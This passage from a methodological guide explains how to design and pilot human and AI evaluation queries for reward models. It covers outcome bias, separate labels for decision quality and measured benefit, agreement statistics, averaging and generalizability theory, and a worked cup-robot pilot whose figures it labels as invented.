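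In the last experiment, 111 students imagined that a classmate was choosing decks of cards for both of them, and that each would win $20 for a red card. In one version, the classmate drew first from a deck with an unknown mix of red and black cards, then switched to an ordinary deck. Switching makes more sense after a black card than after a red one, because a red card suggests that the unknown deck has many red cards. But after two wins, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate decide for them and one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

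Telling evaluators to ignore the result probably won't be enough. Baron and Hershey asked eight students in their first experiment whether results should count, and the seven who said no still showed outcome bias.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart operation case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one result. Participants rated the doctor's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death. When the patient had made the decision, the ratings were 1.76 and 0.90. Only 44 participants said that results shouldn't count, and they too gave higher ratings after a success (1.71 versus 0.96).

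The experiment had no group that rated the decision without seeing a result, so it can't show whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them. The bias may be weaker for other kinds of judgment. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* tried to reproduce the finding that chance results affect how ethical a decision seems, but its main analysis did not find this effect.

Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result is still fair evidence against a decision when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. This is why the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues doesn't suffer from outcome bias. The chatbot could see whether a television had 8K resolution, so a disappointed buyer had a legitimate complaint, and the experiment didn't test honest advice that turned out badly by chance.

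### A good gamble that loses

Suppose a user's washing machine breaks. A new one costs $400. A $60 repair has a 40% chance of working, and if it fails, she has to buy the new machine as well. The chatbot knows these odds and can recommend either option:

| Advice | Cost if the repair works | Cost if it fails | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try the repair first | $60 | $460 | 0.4 × $60 + 0.6 × $460 = $300 |
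| Buy a new machine | $400 | $400 | $400 |

Trying the repair saves $100 on average, so it is good advice if money is all that matters. But the repair fails more than half the time, and a user who has just spent $460 is likely to rate the advice badly.

It may seem that luck would average out over many users. That depends on what they report. If evaluators see both costs and always choose the advice that turned out cheaper, they choose the new machine 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives that advice the higher score, by

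ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

More comparisons would only increase the reward model's confidence in the wrong answer. This can happen even when evaluators are unbiased, because each is right about which option cost less. As in the earlier gamble example, their choices don't show how much better one result was than the other. The same problem can make reckless advice look good. If a chatbot tells people not to bother with backups, nearly all of them will be pleased at first, but a few will later lose years of photographs.

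If the reward model learns from the amounts users spent, luck averages out, and trying the repair comes out $100 ahead on average. Trying the repair also has lower regret in the technical sense, whatever happens to any one machine.

### Two questions and two labels

Having people judge replies only before the results are known rewards replies that sound good, while having them judge only afterwards can penalise replies for bad luck. A designer can ask for judgments at both points, as long as she decides carefully what to reveal to the judges each time.

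Before the result, evaluators should see the facts that the chatbot had and should not see how things turned out. Someone judging the television advice needs the list of features, because without those background facts she would approve of the false claim. Someone judging the washing machine advice needs the price and the odds, but not the news that the repair failed. The procedure could go as follows:

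1. **Ask about the decision.** "Given what the chatbot knew, was this good advice?" Save the answer before showing anything else. Damnjanović, Ilić and colleagues, in *Refinement of Outcome Bias Measurement in the Parental Decision-Making Context*, similarly asked people to rate a decision without a result, to get a baseline unaffected by it. Their study was about parents' decisions, not chatbots. Aiyer and colleagues also cite research in which drawing attention to a decision-maker's intentions reduced outcome bias.
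2. **Reveal the result and ask about the benefit.** Concrete questions are best, such as "How much did you spend?" or "Did you keep the television?" Liang and colleagues collected ratings before and after the result in their test with people, but their early question was about satisfaction, not the quality of the decision.
3. **Follow up on a random sample.** Users who come back on their own may be unusually pleased or angry. Luettgau and colleagues kept about 95% of their participants for two to three weeks, though these were people who had signed up for a study. Where possible, measure what people do as well as what they think. In *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025), a seven-week trial of a nutrition chatbot, participants logged their meals every day.
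4. **Keep the answers as separate labels.** One reward model can learn to predict the quality of the decision, and another the measured benefit. The designer then chooses how much weight each should have. If she averages the answers first, a sound but unlucky reply looks the same as a poor but lucky one.

Separate labels also show her where to look for errors. If evaluators approve of advice that then turns out badly, the chatbot may have been unlucky, or its facts may have been wrong. One case can't settle this, but similar cases can. If the chatbot is right that the repair works 40% of the time, ten failures in a row have a probability of

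0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006

so after ten failures, she should check where the 40% came from.

Experiments on people judging other people support hiding the result at first, and the work on simulated shoppers supports using results in training. But none of the studies described here trained an AI system on both labels or compared that with training on one. A designer could start with advice whose results arrive within days, such as advice on purchases and repairs, and train one version of the chatbot on both labels and another on only the immediate ratings. If both versions lead to the same spending and number of returns, the second question isn't worth asking for that kind of advice.

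## Testing a query before training on the answers

A pilot study can reveal most faults in a query before any training, using a few hours of evaluators' time. It tests one type of query on behaviour that the designer can also measure in some other way. Training two versions of a system and comparing them can also reveal a bad query, but it is more expensive.

### Setting up the pilot

1. Write down what the answers should measure and find a standard for it. If the cup robot should spill less, the standard is the water lost, and the designer can weigh the cups for 60 pairs of runs even if nobody will weigh them during training.
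2. Choose about 60 pairs of runs, from obvious differences to fairly close ones.
3. Divide the evaluators into three groups. One judges each pair from snapshots, one from clips and one from full runs. Anyone who has watched the full run will remember how it ended, so nobody should be in two groups.
4. Add context to a random half. If the context is specific to a pair, such as how full each cup was at the start, give it to each evaluator for half her pairs. If it is general, such as the robot's goal, give it to half the evaluators, because nobody can forget the goal between one pair and the next.
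5. Show each evaluator 20 of the pairs again, ten unchanged and ten with the sides swapped. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) repeated the same 20 scenarios to every participant, which makes people's consistency comparable.
6. Have evaluators choose a side every time and mark each answer as "sure", "fairly sure" or "guessing". The final query should offer "can't tell", but forced choices show whether the guesses contain any information.
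7. Decide in advance which results would change the query.

### Repeat agreement

Repeat agreement is the share of repeated pairs on which an evaluator chooses the same behaviour both times. If it is low, her answers depend on something other than the material. If it is much lower when the two behaviours switch sides of the screen than when they stay in place, their position is affecting her choice.

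In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot replies twice, three days apart, and preferred the same reply both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. With two possible answers and equally hard pairs, someone who gives her usual answer 80% of the time would repeat her choice 68% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

Sometimes the items themselves cause inconsistent ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues found that one evaluator rated the same chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They argue that such material gives people nothing to have a preference about. Dropping those items makes more sense than dropping the evaluator.

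### Agreement between evaluators

Two evaluators can agree often by luck, especially if one answer is much more common than the other. Kappa, the measure of agreement used in earlier sections, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people say whether a clip contains a spill, and each says yes to 10% of clips. If they answered at random at that rate, they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of clips. If they actually agree on 85%, kappa is 0.03 / 0.18 ≈ 0.17. When they choose between two clips shown in random positions, chance agreement is 50%, so the same 85% gives a kappa of 0.70.

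Agreement should be measured by which clip people chose, not by its position. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (*Same Words, Different Judgments*, 2026) found almost no agreement (0.01 to 0.03 on a similar statistic) when they coded answers by position, because people who preferred the same reply had seen it in different positions.

A low kappa suggests that evaluators are guessing or understand the question differently. Recent studies of AI behaviour report high agreement on specific questions. In *PROVE* (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people judged whether simulated robots had completed household tasks, and a second person agreed with the first on 95.4% of 1,000 runs. In *R2S-Eval* (2026), three people compared the quality of robot videos and were unanimous on about 79% of pairs, which corresponds to 86% agreement between any two of them. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people checked whether chatbot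 replies broke a given rule and reached a kappa of 0.76.

People answer harder or vaguer questions less reliably. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts searched long transcripts for every invented value and reached a kappa of 0.40. Broukhim and colleagues asked people to rate chatbot replies from 1 to 100. The reliability of one person's ratings, meaning the share of their variation that reflects real differences between replies, was 0.24 for text and 0.31 for speech. The same measure was 0.88 for the experts in *Eval-Actions* (2026), who scored robots from 1 to 10 on listed criteria such as smoothness and visible collisions.

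### Excerpt and whole

To compare clips with full runs, researchers can calculate the share of evaluators in each group who chose robot A in each pair, then correlate the two groups' shares across all pairs. If evaluators within each group agree with one another but the correlation is low, people are judging something different from the clips than from the full runs.

Broukhim and colleagues found this kind of gap between text and speech. Separate groups rated the same 100 pairs of replies, and averages over about nine people were fairly reliable in both groups (0.74 and 0.81). Yet the groups preferred the same reply in only 53 pairs. Many pairs were close, and the groups agreed more often when the preference was clear, but no one could have found the disagreement from one group's results alone.

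Random error limits how high the correlation can be. If the groups' averages have reliabilities of 0.74 and 0.81, the correlation can't be expected to exceed √(0.74 × 0.81) ≈ 0.77, even if both groups judge exactly the same quality.

When a designer correlates an excerpt's score with a total that includes the excerpt, the result is too high. If a run consists of 20 clips with unrelated scores, each clip still correlates with the total at 1/√20 ≈ 0.22. The remedy, which Murphy and Hall describe, is to leave the excerpt out of the total.

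### Items with a known answer

Of these statistics, only accuracy on items with a known answer tests validity directly, but very easy items mainly catch people who aren't paying attention. Broukhim and colleagues excluded between 9% and 13% of their participants for preferring a nonsensical reply to a coherent one.

Someone who passes an easy test may still be unable to answer the real question. For *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), a software engineer and the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 separately read 30 failed runs and ten successful ones to find the mistake. Both avoided flagging the successful runs, but in the failed runs they put most of their labels where the agent's chance of success had already fallen or wasn't changing.

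The standard also has to match the question. Task scores, for example, would be the wrong standard for checking answers to "Which robot do you prefer?" In *RoboArena* (2025), evaluators scored how much of a task each of two robots had completed and also said which robot they preferred. Their preferences didn't match the scores in 11% of comparisons, sometimes because both robots had done equally well but one moved more decisively.

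### What averaging can fix

The Spearman-Brown formula, which helped earlier to choose the number of clips, works for evaluators too if their errors are random. Suppose each judgment is the true quality plus an independent error. Write T for the variance of the true quality and E for the variance of the errors. The reliability of one judgment is

r = T / (T + E)

Averaging k judgments divides the error variance by k, so the reliability becomes T / (T + E/k). Dividing the top and bottom by T + E, and multiplying both by k, gives

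r_k = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.4, three judgments combined have a reliability of 1.2 / 1.8 = 0.67, and six have a reliability of 2.4 / 3 = 0.80. With r = 0.24, which Broukhim and colleagues found for text, a reliability of 0.80 requires 13 people.

The formula can't detect an error that everyone shares. Suppose robot A truly deserves 5 out of 10 and robot B deserves 6, and each evaluator's scores have a random error with a standard deviation of 2. In one case, that is the only error. In the other, everyone also gives A two extra points for its smooth walk. The table shows how often the average score correctly favours B:

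| Evaluators averaged | Random error only | With the shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 36% |
| 9 | 86% | 14% |
| 25 | 96% | 4% |

Averaging evaluators' answers makes the group more certain of whatever its members already tend to believe. If they share a bias, paying for 24 more evaluators makes the result worse.

### More evaluators or more excerpts

The Spearman-Brown formula treats all error as one quantity. Generalizability theory splits it by source (NCME, *Introduction to Generalizability Theory Slides*, 2025), so a designer can see whether the evaluators or the excerpts cause most of it.

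Hill, Charalambous and Kraft (2012), in *When Rater Reliability Is Not Enough*, used the theory to study ratings of maths teaching. Nine trained raters scored three filmed lessons by each of eight teachers. For the richness of the mathematics, the variation in scores came from these sources:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences between teachers | 42.5% |
| Differences between one teacher's lessons | 10.5% |
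| Some raters being stricter than others | 6.2% |
| Raters favouring particular teachers | 7.8% |
| Everything else | 33.0% |

Only the first row is about the teachers themselves. If R raters all watch the same L lessons by each teacher, the reliability of a ranking of the teachers is

42.5 / [42.5 + 10.5/L + 7.8/R + 33/(L × R)]

The formula leaves out strictness because a strict rater marks every teacher down equally. With four ratings per teacher, it gives 0.69 for four lessons and one rater, 0.71 for two lessons and two raters, and 0.67 for one lesson and four raters. The same figures would give about 0.75 for four lessons with a different rater for each, even though differences in strictness would then count.

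Excerpts can matter much more than this. *Generalizability Theory and Performance Assessment* gives an example from Brennan in which people's results depended heavily on which task they did. Five tasks with three raters gave a reliability of 0.73, while ten tasks with one rater gave 0.82 with a third fewer ratings. A designer whose robot behaves very differently from run to run should therefore collect ratings of more runs rather than more ratings of each run.

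Hill and colleagues also showed that raters can agree closely on a question that does little to distinguish between teachers. Raters agreed 85% of the time about major mathematical errors, mostly because such errors were rare, but differences between teachers explained only 13% of the variation in those scores. For mathematical language, raters agreed just 55% of the time, yet differences between teachers explained 42% of the variation.

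The right number of raters depends on what the scores are for. With three lessons and two raters, scores for student participation had a reliability of 0.81 for ranking teachers but 0.60 for comparing them with a fixed standard, because the raters differed in strictness. These figures are rough because they come from only eight teachers. But *The reliability of classroom observations and student surveys in non-research settings* (2025) also found that reliability in Argentine schools ranged from 0.4 to 0.8, depending mostly on how raters were assigned to teachers.

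### Whether to trust confident answers

People are poor at telling which of their judgments are right, so keeping only the answers that evaluators feel sure about is not a reliable filter. *Not So Fast* describes three studies of first impressions from photos and videos in which confidence was of little use, except that people were less accurate in the few cases where they had no confidence at all. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), confidence correlated with correctness at only 0.06 among experts and 0.10 among junior researchers.

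Confidence may be more useful for comparing questions. *Meta-Accuracy of Personality Impressions* cites a 2009 study in which people were most confident about extraversion, the only trait for which their judgments matched the standard. The strength of a preference may also help. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated 74% of their "much better" choices and 59% of their "slightly better" ones, but there were so few comparisons that the difference could be due to chance.

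Seeing an AI's answer makes confidence even less informative. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people classifying news articles became more confident after seeing an AI's prediction, whether or not it matched the reference label. When the prediction contradicted the reference label, the share of people who gave the reference answer fell from 26% to 18%.

Unless a pilot shows otherwise, a designer should treat "guessing" as "can't tell" and give all other answers equal weight.

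### Checking AI raters

An AI rater needs the same tests as a human rater. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PRIMT*, ask models about the same robot runs several times with the order shuffled, and use the share of matching votes to estimate confidence. This can reveal position bias, but not a mistake that the model makes every time. As *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) notes, one model's repeated ratings aren't independent, so the Spearman-Brown formula would exaggerate the benefit of averaging them.

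Agreement with existing labels is misleading if the labels are wrong. In *PROVE*, the simulator's success checks matched people's verdicts on only 69% of 6,500 runs. The checks accepted a mug lying on its side. They also accepted a run in which the robot turned a kettle's heat up instead of down, because the knob was still in the low range. An AI rater would agree with these checks 69% of the time if it always gave the same verdict as people, but 100% of the time if it copied all the checks' mistakes.

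Lyu and colleagues then tested four robot control systems. The checks and the *PROVE* rater disagreed on 8,677 runs, and people reviewed all of these without knowing which had given which verdict. The reviewers agreed with the *PROVE* rater 95% of the time, and one system fell from second place to last. This is strong evidence against the checks, but nobody reviewed the other 17,000 or so runs, so any errors that the checks and the rater shared would have gone unnoticed.

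Human labels can be flawed too. The experts in *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) saw the same information as the AI judge. This is a fair test of whether the judge reasons as they do, but if that information leaves out a fact, both will miss it. To find out whether the verdicts are right, at least some evaluators need to see more than the judge does.

The AI's score also depends on whom it is compared with. In *The Collaboration Tax*, the AI judge's kappa with the majority of four experts was 0.71, while the experts' kappa with one another was 0.40. This doesn't show that the AI is better than an expert, because a majority vote is less noisy than any one person's judgment. A fairer test would compare both the AI and a single expert with the majority vote of the other three.

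Accuracy alone can flatter a judge. If 80% of runs succeed, a judge that approves everything is right 80% of the time. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, therefore measure sensitivity, the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The true success rate is then

(share accepted − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

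*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge with 90% sensitivity and a 30% false-positive rate. If it accepts 66% of runs, the true success rate is (0.66 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 60%. Estimating the two rates takes human labels, though. On a text benchmark, Choi and colleagues found that in only six of 56 pairings of a judge and a model would using the judge take fewer human labels than checking a random sample of answers directly.

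### A complete pilot for the cup robot

Suppose a designer wants the cup robot to spill less. Her draft query shows two random two-second clips and asks "Which robot do you prefer?" To test it, she films 60 pairs of forty-second runs, weighing every cup before and after to make sure the losses in each pair differ by at least 10 ml.

Five evaluators judge single frames, five judge clips and five judge full runs. Each answers 80 queries, including the 20 repeats. At the earlier estimates of 4, 5 and 45 seconds per query, this takes six hours of evaluators' time in total. For half her pairs, each evaluator also sees how full the cups were at the start. All the results are invented:

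| Measure | Frames | Clips | Full runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer on repeats, sides unchanged | 60% | 88% | 82% |
| Same answer on repeats, sides swapped | 42% | 86% | 80% |
| Agreement between two evaluators | 53% | 80% | 72% |
| Kappa | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Correlation with the full-run group | 0.05 | 0.35 | – |
| One evaluator right, without starting levels | 52% | 59% | 66% |
| One evaluator right, with starting levels | 52% | 61% | 82% |
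| Majority of five right | 52% | 62% | 80% |

Without the scales, the designer would have chosen clips, which had the best repeat agreement and kappa. But the majority was right on only 37 of the 60 pairs (62%, with a 95% interval of 49% to 73%), which isn't clearly better than chance.

The clip and full-run answers correlate at only 0.35, which is too low for random error to explain. Using kappa as an estimate of one evaluator's reliability, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.88 for the average of five clip evaluators and 0.80 for the average of five full-run evaluators, so the two averages could correlate at up to √(0.88 × 0.80) ≈ 0.84. When the designer measures how much each robot sways, she finds that the clip group's majority chose the smoother walk in 54 of the 60 pairs. More evaluators would repeat this mistake, so she stops using clips for this question.

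The other results lead to these decisions:

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| With frames, 29 of 50 answers changed after a swap, and 24 of those were for the left side both times | Drop frames, and keep randomising the sides |
| Starting levels raised accuracy on full runs from 66% to 82% | Always show them |
| Several full-run evaluators say they preferred the faster robot | Ask about spilled water, not preference |
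| On full runs, "sure" answers were right 78% of the time, "fairly sure" 76% and "guessing" 53% | Replace "guessing" with "can't tell", and weight the rest equally |

She also tries two AI raters on the full runs. The first matches the clip group's majority on 55 pairs but is right about the water on only 38, while the second matches the majority on 36 and is right on 53. If she had used the clip answers as her standard, she would have picked the less accurate rater.

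The revised query shows two full runs side by side, with this text above them: "Cup A started full and cup B started three-quarters full. Which robot lost less water on the way to the table?" People can answer "left", "right", "about the same" or "can't tell", and anyone who chooses "can't tell" says what they would need to see.

Because the designer changed the wording as well as the material, she tests the new query on 40 new pairs with five new evaluators. A single evaluator is now right 88% of the time, and kappa is 0.68. She starts collecting training data with one evaluator per pair, since an hour then covers 80 pairs instead of about 27 with three evaluators each. She sends every tenth pair to three people, and she weighs the cups for a few runs each week in case the robot learns a way of spilling that the camera doesn't show.
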